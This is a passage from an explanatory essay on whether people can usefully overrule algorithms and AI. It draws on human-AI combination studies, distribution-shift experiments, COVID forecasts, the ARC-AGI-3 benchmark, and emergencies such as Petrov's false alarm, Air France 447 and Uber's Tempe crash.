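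One reason may be that companies don't keep the record Meehl recommended. In a survey of forecasters described by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded why they changed forecasts, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did this effectively. A planner who sees only that a forecast was too high can't tell whether she raised it for a bad reason or was unlucky.

### When people and AI do better together

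In laboratory experiments, researchers know the right answers and can test people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Hedges' g measures each difference as the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

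That average hides a sharp division. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, letting a person make the final decision lowered its performance (g = −0.54). One team of researchers ran both kinds of task with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
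| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. People can see whether a bird has a red beak, so they can catch many of the AI's mistakes and accept its help in other cases. They are barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they have little basis for disagreeing with the AI. The clerk is probably like the people identifying birds if she can open the widow's bank statement, and more like the people judging hotel reviews if she can't.

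The results varied greatly between experiments, and these two groups don't account for all of the variation. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case for adding explanations to improve overrides.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked at 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone.

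AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The update also excludes simple predictive models, so it offers little evidence about software that scores bail or benefit claims. Its results suggest that more capable AI hasn't by itself made people better at choosing when to overrule it. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. Only three experiments in the 2024 collection set such a division in advance.

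To follow the advice to use whichever is better alone, the person or the algorithm, a council has to know which is better before the decision is made. The answer may differ between ordinary and unusual claims.

### Why extra information isn't enough

These studies use different benchmarks. The bail study compared judges with the software itself, the hotline study compared workers with a corrected version of a faulty score, and the trial by Grimon and Mills compared workers who had a tool with colleagues who had none. Because the comparisons differ, the bail study doesn't prove that overrides fail, nor does the trial prove that they work.

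Still, overrides tended to help when people had relevant information that the system lacked, such as the family's correct history. They tended to do harm when people reweighed information the system had already used, or added a fact that predicted little. The weaker bail judges had the same written reports as the stronger ones, and planners who could see every past result still raised forecasts that they should have lowered. Extra information can therefore help people do better than the software, but only if they recognise which parts matter.

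An organisation could use this to decide who may overrule which decisions. The hotline required a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and workers still declined to investigate a third of the calls that the software had flagged as mandatory. A council could ask the clerk to name the fact the software lacked. It would readily accept "the payments went to an undertaker" but would at least review "she sounds honest". In theory, an organisation could also let only people with a good record overrule the software, but Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably rate individual judges even with hundreds of cases for a typical judge.

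### Nearly all of these cases were ordinary

The average is again a poor guide to unforeseen cases. Suppose that one in every thousand bail cases was truly unforeseen, or about 38 in the whole sample. Even if the judges had got all of those right and the software had got them all wrong, the judges' misconduct rate would have changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The gap between judges and software was 2.4 points, so no one could tell from the result whether the judges were excellent or terrible at unforeseen cases.

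Even the good results support, at most, the claim that people can judge cases that are new to the model but not to them. The families with wrong scores in Allegheny County were of a kind common in both the workers' experience and the software's training data, but the software had received wrong data about them. A planner who raises a forecast because of next month's special offer is correcting for something the software missed, but she has seen special offers before.

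To study cases that are new to both people and models, researchers would have to deliberately give them unfamiliar material. The pandemic could have provided an accidental test in the bail study, but the study's data end on 16 March 2020, because the pandemic had begun and the city stopped using the software.

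## Are people better than models at situations new to both?

In the spring of 2020, neither the loan officer nor the lender's model had ever dealt with a hotel worker living on state-paid wages while his hotel was closed. But the loan officer could use causal knowledge. She knew that a government order had closed the hotel, so the guests might well come back once the order ended, which they wouldn't if the hotel had gone bankrupt. She could also reason by analogy, for example from seaside hotels that close every winter and take their staff back in spring. And she could ring the hotel to ask if it was keeping his job open, whereas a model whose only input is a fixed application form can't get any further information.

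The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms do best in stable worlds, where the future resembles the past. In the spring of 2020, lending conditions were about as unstable as they get. But even if algorithms do badly in such conditions, people might do just as badly.

The main reason to expect experts to do no better than models in new situations is that they learn from past cases too. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) describes expert intuition as rapid judgement that relies on recognising similarities to other situations, built up over long experience. On that description, a loan officer with twenty years' experience has also been trained on past loans, and on far fewer than the model. She may also draw the wrong analogy. If the case reminds her of seaside hotels, she will approve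 the loan, but if it reminds her of the 2008 financial crisis, she may refuse it.

Causal knowledge is a better answer to this objection, because a person can combine familiar facts to fit a situation nobody has seen. But developers can also build causal knowledge into software, as in physics-based weather models, so whether people have an advantage has to be tested.

### Experiments that shifted the data on purpose

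In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) thought that earlier experiments had given AI an unfair advantage because the test cases came from the same distribution as the training data. They trained simple models on one part of a data set and drew some of the test cases from the rest. Two of the tasks were to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release and whether they would reoffend within two years. The third was to pick a person's profession out of five from a short online biography.

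For each task, 1,296 people recruited online judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases apiece. The table gives the accuracy of those who had no help from the model.

| Task | Unfamiliar cases | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | Defendants under 25 | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | Defendants under 26 | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
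| Profession | Biographies under 281 characters | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model's lead shrank on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks. In the two tasks about defendants, this was because the model's accuracy fell more than people's. People's accuracy fell by about five points, while the model's fell by 13 points in one task and 9 in the other. On young defendants, both did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With biographies, people were more accurate on the unfamiliar cases than on the familiar ones, but the model was still eight points ahead.

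When people could see the model's predictions, they never did significantly better than the model alone, even on unfamiliar cases. An interactive display that let them change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change didn't make them more accurate either. In the two defendant tasks, it led more of them to say the help was useful.

When judging defendants, people agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases. In the task about release terms, they were also less likely to share its mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised that the model was more likely to be wrong. But participants who never saw its predictions showed the same pattern, so at least part of the change must have come from people and the model judging young defendants differently. When judging biographies, people agreed with the model slightly more often on unfamiliar cases, perhaps because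 a short text left them unsure.

The experiment favored people in two ways. Young defendants were new only to the model, since every participant had met people under 25. Liu and colleagues also chose the divisions that reduced the models' accuracy most, so the drop is larger than a typical shift would cause. However, the participants were members of the public, and a judge or recruiter might have done better.

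### People adjust when someone warns them

More recent work suggests that people have trouble telling which cases are unusual. In an online experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants could adjust an AI's predictions. The best adjustment was larger for cases outside the AI's training range than for ordinary ones. Participants who saw both kinds made adjustments that were too similar, and their answers were 143–176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

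Suppose the AI's estimates are 2 too low on ordinary cases and 20 too low on unusual ones. Someone who sees only unusual cases can learn to add about 20. Someone who sees both kinds and adds 11 every time will be off by 9 on both.

A warning on the unusual cases reduced the participants' distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. A message confirming that a case was ordinary reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, had similarly found that a score for how familiar a case was helped users of medical software disregard unreliable results.

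So people can do useful work on unfamiliar cases once they know which cases are unfamiliar. But these warnings come from software that checks whether a value lies outside the training data, so it would flag a claimant aged 110 and miss the widow.

Without a warning, people may need to see the system fail before they stop trusting it. Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from five experiments with 1,074 participants. In one, people solved chess problems with an AI whose advice got worse partway through. Their performance fell sharply, then partly recovered over the remaining ten problems. In the experiments on art and on skin disease, misleading advice made people less accurate than they were before seeing it. In the art experiment, the people who best resisted bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good, which suggests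 that some of them distrusted the AI in general.

These experiments tested bad advice, but the cases weren't necessarily unusual. A distribution shift may still look much like this to a clerk, because software that has been right for years starts to be wrong. Mistakes would do more harm in the clerk's work than in ten chess problems that take an afternoon at most, because ten wrongly stopped benefits would leave ten households without money.

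### What experts expected in April 2020

The early pandemic was new to nearly everyone, and two research teams recorded forecasts as it happened. Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public in Britain, almost all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. They asked for four estimates about the end of the year, each with a range that people thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

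| Estimate for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range was right | Public whose range was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |

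(The outcomes in the last three rows are themselves estimates, because nobody counted every infection.)

Expertise clearly helped. The typical expert was off by a factor of about three on infections, compared with a factor of 25 for the typical member of the public. Numeracy doesn't fully explain the gap, since even the most numerate quarter of the public did worse than the experts. Knowledge of earlier epidemics, or of how infections spread, evidently carried over somewhat to a new disease.

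The experts' knowledge didn't carry over well enough to make their forecasts good. Their median forecast for deaths was well under half the true figure. They also underestimated their own uncertainty, which is more worrying for human oversight. About 75% of their ranges would have contained the answer if they had been well calibrated, but on deaths only 36% did. A reviewer who is wrong but confident won't ask for help or delay an irreversible step, as an unsure reviewer might. The same overconfidence makes a model's confidence score useless on an unfamiliar case.

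Other early forecasts were no better. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found that healthcare workers predicted the pandemic's course better than other people did but still underestimated it. Recchia and colleagues cite a mid-March German survey in which people estimated the country's deaths by the end of the year. Deaths passed the median estimate 16 days later. Experts don't always underestimate, though. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, four of seven published "best case" forecasts predicted more deaths than occurred.

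The survey is limited as evidence about experts. Recchia and colleagues recruited them through social media and defined "expert" broadly, including 65 statisticians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. The government's advisers may have done better. Deaths by December also depended on political decisions that nobody had yet made. People did badly, but no model was tested on the same four questions, so the survey doesn't show that software would have done better.

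People have one advantage at the very start of a new situation, because they can make a forecast before a model is available. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes weekly surveys of American disease modellers that began in mid-February 2020, before any large computer model of the outbreak was public in the United States. Similarly, when a council receives a new kind of claim, a clerk can give an opinion the same morning.

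### People against epidemic models

By autumn 2020, there were models to compare people with. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts from October 2020 to March 2021 for *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Volunteers, mostly from a research centre in London, used a website to predict cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The study compared their forecasts mainly with a combination of about five models from other research groups.

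Bosse and colleagues scored each forecast on a set of ranges. For a range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the penalty is

0.05 × width of the range + distance by which the outcome misses it

Suppose one forecaster expects between 100,000 and 110,000 cases and another expects between 80,000 and 140,000. If there are 105,000 cases, the first gets a penalty of 500 and the second 3,000. If there are 120,000, the first gets 10,500 and the second still gets 3,000. A narrow range therefore gets a smaller penalty than a wide one only when the outcome falls inside or near it. The full score averages penalties like these for several ranges and for the forecaster's middle estimate.

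In forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's average penalty was 11% lower than that of the combined models for cases, but 26% higher for deaths. Bosse and colleagues think people may be good at foreseeing changes that are hard to put into a model, but struggle to calculate how today's cases turn into deaths several weeks later. Software is well suited to calculations with delays like these.

The clearest example of the crowd's advantage came in November 2020, when German cases stopped rising. Nobody predicted the turn. One of Bosse and colleagues' models assumed that each infected person would keep infecting the same number of others, so it extended the rising curve and greatly overshot. The crowd adapted fastest, possibly because its members knew that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its testing rules on 11 November. The model included causal knowledge about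 infection but could not account for an announcement.

People were again too sure of themselves. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's 90% ranges contained the true number of cases only 55% of the time, and four weeks ahead only 38%. The models were also overconfident about cases, but less so.

A typical crowd forecast combined the views of only six people. Most volunteers gave up after one week, and the only two people who took part every week co-wrote the study. A British follow-up in the summer of 2021, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, found that people did about as well as the combined models on cases and deaths, though the result depended on details of the scoring. It also tested a method in which people predicted how fast the virus would spread and software converted their predictions into case and death numbers. This did about as well as people's direct forecasts on cases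 and worse on deaths.

By October 2020 the virus was no longer new. Forecasters had already seen one lockdown bring cases down, so they knew what effect to expect from another. Its announcement was much like Meehl's broken leg, a plain fact that the model didn't have. Two earlier comparisons by Farrow and colleagues, which Bosse and colleagues describe, test novelty more fairly. People beat computer models at predicting two American flu seasons, but did slightly worse than the models at predicting the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in the Americas in 2014 and 2015, when it was largely unknown there.

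There is little evidence that people are generally better than models at situations new to both. People did better than software when they understood the situation and had news that the software lacked. When the disease was unfamiliar to them as well, they did slightly worse than the software. This result counts against the argument for human oversight, but it is weak evidence because the gap was small and came from a single outbreak.

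A record of who did better in the past may not help to decide whom to trust next time either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combines a person's estimate with an AI's:

combined estimate = a + b × person's estimate + c × AI's estimate

The researchers learned the weights a, b and c from all topics but one, then tested them on the topic they had left out. On some topics these weights did as well, or nearly as well, as weights learned from the topic itself, and on questions about prices they did better. But the relation between human and AI estimates could change from topic to topic in ways that were hard to anticipate. A council that knows its clerks beat the software on last year's claims can't assume they will also do so on a kind of claim that is new to both.

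### Can general-purpose models close the gap?

The forecasting models in these studies were narrow, and people who want to build more general models say this narrowness is the whole problem. A large language model has been trained on text about lockdowns, seaside hotels and bankruptcies, so it may be able to use the same causal facts and analogies as the loan officer. If it can search the web or send messages, it can also look for new information.

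This reply is strong only for cases that are new to the narrow model but not to everyone. Nearly everything a clerk knows about funerals is written down somewhere. In cases new to everyone, a model would have to figure out how an unfamiliar situation works, and some researchers have built a test of this ability.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of hundreds of turn-based games that human designers made by hand. The player gets no instructions and no stated goal, and has to find out by trying things what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a player can't win by having read a great deal. When ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the test, released it on 25 March 2026, it gave people a score of 100% and the leading AI systems 0.26%. (The 100% means that people could solve every game, and not that every person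 solved every game.)

This apparently strong evidence for a special human ability held up for less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on 3 September under the standard conditions, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9%, with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

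With the more helpful software, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, so it wasn't blindly trying every move. ARC Prize set that baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games. It had expected people to keep learning from fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games. The model also wrote itself compact notes on how each game worked, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. These notes, which it developed by exploring, are at least a working substitute for causal knowledge.

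Anyone who argues that only people can make sense of a situation they have never met now has to explain this result. But the score depended heavily on the software around the model. With the model at its maximum reasoning effort, changing that software raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. At a lower setting, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. A council that buys a model because of its published score may therefore get very different results once its own contractor has built the model into a benefits system.

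### What the games leave out

ARC Prize itself points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In such a game, the same move in the same position always has the same effect. A player can press a button, see the result at once and lose only a move.

The loan officer has none of this. She can't lend to the hotel worker several times to see how it turns out. If she approves the loan, she will find out in a year or two whether he repays, but many other things will have changed by then, so she may not learn why. If she refuses him, she will never find out whether he would have repaid. A mistake in either direction also harms somebody, which rules out most experiments. The goal is open to dispute too, since the lender, the borrower and the government might each want something different from a loan made in a pandemic.

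These differences are as much a problem for people as for models. People learn poorly from delayed and ambiguous feedback, and the experts of April 2020 had to forecast under those conditions. The games can't show whether a model that learns quickly from instant, harmless feedback will also judge well when it has only one try. They also can't show whether it would recognise that it should stop and ask, because players get no credit for handing a decision over to someone else.

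Results on more realistic material are mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared AI with members of the public on questions ranging from specialist knowledge to spotting deception. The AI was about 19 percentage points more accurate on average. Its help made people more accurate when the AI was right, but didn't meaningfully benefit them when it was wrong. Specialists might have caught more mistakes, and the questions weren't chosen for being unfamiliar. But as general-purpose models improve, reviewers have to find rarer errors in work that increasingly exceeds their own abilities, and this experiment gives little reason to think ordinary reviewers can do that.

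### How would anyone know that a case is new?

The council could, with some effort, search its 300,000 old claims for any that involved a funeral collection. Outsiders can't do that with a general-purpose model whose developer keeps its training data secret. Even the developer would have trouble. It could search for an exact copy of a test question, but the model might have learned the answer from a translation, a summary or a forum discussion of a similar problem. There is also no agreed standard for how similar two cases must be to count as the same.

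A model that correctly answers a supposedly new question may have worked out the answer or reproduced it from its training data. Only the first is a reason to trust the model with another unfamiliar case.

One way round the problem is to alter questions that the model has probably seen. In an invented example, a model scores 90% on published medical exam questions, then 70% after a researcher replaces the correct option in each with "none of these", which becomes the right answer. The drop could mean that the model had memorised answers or that the new questions are harder. Testing doctors on the same change helps separate the two explanations. If their score falls from 85% to 70%, difficulty accounts for about 15 of the model's 20 lost points, and only the other five suggest memorisation.

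Another way is to write new questions and keep them secret, as ARC Prize does with some of its games. A model then can't have memorized those particular games, but it may have practiced on similar ones. Once the first games were public in March, any developer could have trained a model on others like them, and we can't tell from the September score alone how much of the improvement came from that. People have the same advantage, since most of the 500 who played had probably played a video game before, and that isn't considered cheating.

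The council needs some idea of how the model will handle claims that come after the widow's. For her claim alone, it may not matter whether the model has seen a funeral collection before, as long as it gets the decision right. To test the model on unfamiliar cases, the council could ask its longest-serving clerks for the strangest claims they remember and a few they invent, then give the software and a newly hired clerk the same claims and bank statements and compare their decisions. The test would be most informative the first time, because once the claims reach the developer, they may end up in the next version's training data.

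## Can a person step in effectively during an emergency?

In aircraft, cars and missile-warning centres, people have to judge an unfamiliar case within minutes or seconds, often after hours in which nothing happened. A benefits clerk can put an odd claim aside until she has phoned the claimant, but a pilot whose autopilot switches off over the Atlantic has to fly the plane while he works out what went wrong. In the best-documented emergencies, much of the automation followed rules that engineers wrote rather than rules learned from past cases, but the person supervising it had the same job as someone supervising a trained model.

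### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why long quiet periods make an operator's job harder. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible and leaves them the rest, which usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Operators then have to handle the hardest moments without the routine work that used to prepare them.

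Operators' manual skills deteriorate when they only monitor an automated process. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Someone who ran the plant by hand for years and has since only watched it may perform like a beginner again. When he takes over, something has probably gone wrong already, so he needs more skill than usual. His knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

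The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person who has to take over suddenly has no time to do that.

The operator also can't make up for this by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

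Operators get less practice at handling failures as automation becomes more reliable. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours and an operator watches it for 1,500 hours a year, the operator will face a failure about once every seven years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she also recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Where a process can fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and she argued that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

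Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and doesn't measure how often people fail when they take over. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on it, objects to treating variation in how people work as a fault to control. It argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom work if people didn't adapt them to circumstances. The most famous success of a human overseer depended on this willingness to depart from procedure.

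### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker outside Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very tense. RFE/RL reports that Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

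Petrov had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles were too few to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he gave the lack of a ground radar signal as another reason to doubt the alarm. But radar can only detect missiles once they rise above the horizon, which would have happened minutes later, according to *Physics Today*. The lack of a signal was therefore weak evidence at first and became strong as the minutes passed. The false alarm came from a single satellite, Cosmos 1382, and the usual explanation is that it registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

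Petrov's inference from the number of missiles was weaker than the inference from a broken leg in Meehl's example. Anyone could read the number off the screen, but nobody had seen a nuclear first strike, so interpreting the number required a theory of American strategy. Petrov later described his decision as partly an educated guess.

Some arithmetic shows how much each piece of evidence might have contributed:

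odds of a real attack = (how often attacks happen / how often false alarms happen) × (chance that an attack looks like this / chance that a false alarm looks like this)

Suppose an attack happens once in 100 years and a false alarm once a year. Before anyone looks at the details, the odds of a real attack are 1 to 100. If one attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds drop to 1 to 1,000. If radar would miss a real attack only 1% of the time, its failure to detect anything lowers the odds to about 1 to 100,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why an independent sensor can provide stronger evidence than an inference about how an enemy would attack.

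### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, Petrov's inference would have led to the wrong conclusion. Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a full-scale Soviet strike. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any incoming missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate.

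A technician had put a training tape simulating a massive attack into a computer in live use, so the screens showed just what an officer would expect from a real attack. Only sensors outside the faulty computer could show whether the attack was real. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, the Pentagon's investigator said they could never reproduce the failure that sent the exercise data to the main warning centres.

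On 3 and 6 June 1980, displays at American command centres showed large numbers of missiles, such as 200 or 2,000. Different centres saw different numbers at different times, which was a clue that the fault lay in the computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that commanders suspended the alert because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. The supposed cause was a 46-cent chip. After the 3 June alarm, engineers changed the program to recognise the error if it recurred. When a similar error occurred three days later, the program didn't immediately identify it, and bomber crews started their engines.

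(Accounts of these nights conflict. The National Security Archive says that a phone call reporting a Soviet attack woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists dates the call to June 1980. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), which reconstructs the June alarms from declassified papers, also notes differences between them.)

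### How much do the false alarms prove?

People handled all four of these alarms without starting a war, but four successes say little about the rate of failure. If p is the chance that people mishandle such an alarm, the chance that they handle four in a row correctly is

(1 − p)⁴

If people mishandled 53% of such alarms, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in this record. At the usual statistical standard, we therefore can't rule out that people would mishandle about half of them. With Petrov's night alone, we couldn't even rule out a failure rate of 95%. The record may also be biased toward successes, because if one of these alarms had ended in nuclear war, there might be few historians left to record it.

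All four warnings were also false. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have the same perfect record, so these cases can't show whether people would recognise a real attack.

No one person stood alone between an alarm and a launch. Petrov's job was to report what the satellites showed, and his superiors would have had to decide how to respond. We can't know whether they would have waited for the radar. After the June alarms, the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter in a memo quoted by Time that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally produce misleading indications. He also assured Carter there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

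That confidence may have been excessive, but the distinction was useful. The American commanders could take steps short of launching, such as putting crews on alert, and reverse them when the sensors still showed no attack. Even those steps carried some risk, because Soviet observers might have taken them for preparations to attack. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was less comfortable than Brown. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, he says that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complains of complacency in dealing with them.

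In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment, not a treaty. It also covers only part of what helped in 1979, when people controlled the decision but also needed information that hadn't passed through the faulty computer. A president with a few minutes and a single summary compiled by software would be in control but have nothing to check the summary against.

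### Air France 447: a handover that worked and a rescue that didn't

In the nuclear alarms, people had to detect that a system was wrong. On Air France flight 447, the automation handed control to the pilots once it could no longer rely on its inputs, as a deferring system should. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent.

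The captain, who had 10,988 flying hours, had just left the cockpit to rest. A co-pilot with 2,936 hours was flying, and a more experienced co-pilot, with 6,547 hours, was assisting him. The times below are in Universal Time and come from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

| Time | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
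| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. | The flying pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The nose rises to 11 degrees within ten seconds. | The assisting pilot says they have lost the speeds. He then notices the climb and asks the flying pilot several times to descend. |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display works again after 29 seconds. The plane has lost about 50 knots. | The flying pilot has lowered the nose somewhat, but the plane is still climbing. |
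| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. | The flying pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
| About 2:11:42 | The plane is soon falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The speed readings become invalid and the warning stops. | The captain returns. |
| About 2:12:17 | The speed readings become valid again and the warning restarts. | The flying pilot lowers the nose. |
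| 2:14:28 | The plane hits the sea, killing everyone on board. | |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots learn in their first few hours of training to recover by lowering the nose, but none of the three men ever mentioned a stall.

BEA offers several possible reasons. Another alarm was sounding almost constantly, so the pilots may not have taken in the stall warning. If they did, they may have doubted it, because it had already sounded briefly twice, just after the autopilot disconnected. The flying pilot may have mistaken the shaking of the stalled plane for a sign that it was going too fast. The Airbus's computers normally prevent a stall, but that protection had gone. His colleague read out the message about it, but the flying pilot may not have understood what it meant. A guidance display was also showing commands to raise the nose.

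The stall warning stopped when the speed readings became invalid, even though the plane was deep in the stall, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but the alarm could easily have made it seem like a mistake.

The plane hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, but the time for useful action was far shorter, since the continuous stall warning began after only 46 seconds. The captain came back 97 seconds after the disconnection. He had nearly four times the flying pilot's experience, but he didn't know what had just happened. BEA thinks he would have needed to question the co-pilots, but the urgency prevented it. He lacked the current knowledge of the situation that Bainbridge's operators came in early to get. A remote helper assisting a driverless car could face the same difficulty.

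The pilots could have gained time by holding the nose and the thrust steady until the left speed display recovered, which took half a minute. The instruments for the plane's attitude and altitude still worked. Holding steady would probably have kept everyone alive, but it takes skill, because somebody has to fly the plane by hand at high altitude, where small movements have large effects.

These pilots may never have properly had that skill, so it isn't clear that they had lost it. All three had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous training season. BEA criticises their grasp of the physics of high-altitude flight, which the airline's manual explained over 38 pages. It also points out that airline safety depended on pilots remembering how to recognise and respond to a stall, although they would seldom meet even the first signs of one in their careers.

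Neither a single disaster nor Petrov's single success is a good guide to how often people step in effectively. BEA also studied earlier flights on which Airbus speed readings had failed. Crews on those flights frequently mentioned doubting the stall warning, yet they survived, so the doubt alone evidently wasn't fatal.

### Tempe: the last second of a car journey

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, at up to 45 miles per hour, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

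| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle. | Still looking down. |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will travel along the next lane. | The car has come out of a bend, and an attentive driver could now see the woman. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". | Still looking down. |
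| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle. | Still looking down. |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert. | Looks up about a second before impact. |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer. |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The software had tracked her for more than five seconds, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a series of new objects and predicted that most of them would stay still. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

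Uber could have foreseen this situation, because its operators had met people crossing in the middle of the road and the company's training covered them. In the terms used earlier, the case was rare but known. The builders could have prepared the software for it, but they relied on the operator instead. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it programmed a one-second pause in which the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If full automatic braking after the pause couldn't prevent the crash, the software wouldn't brake hard to make it less severe.

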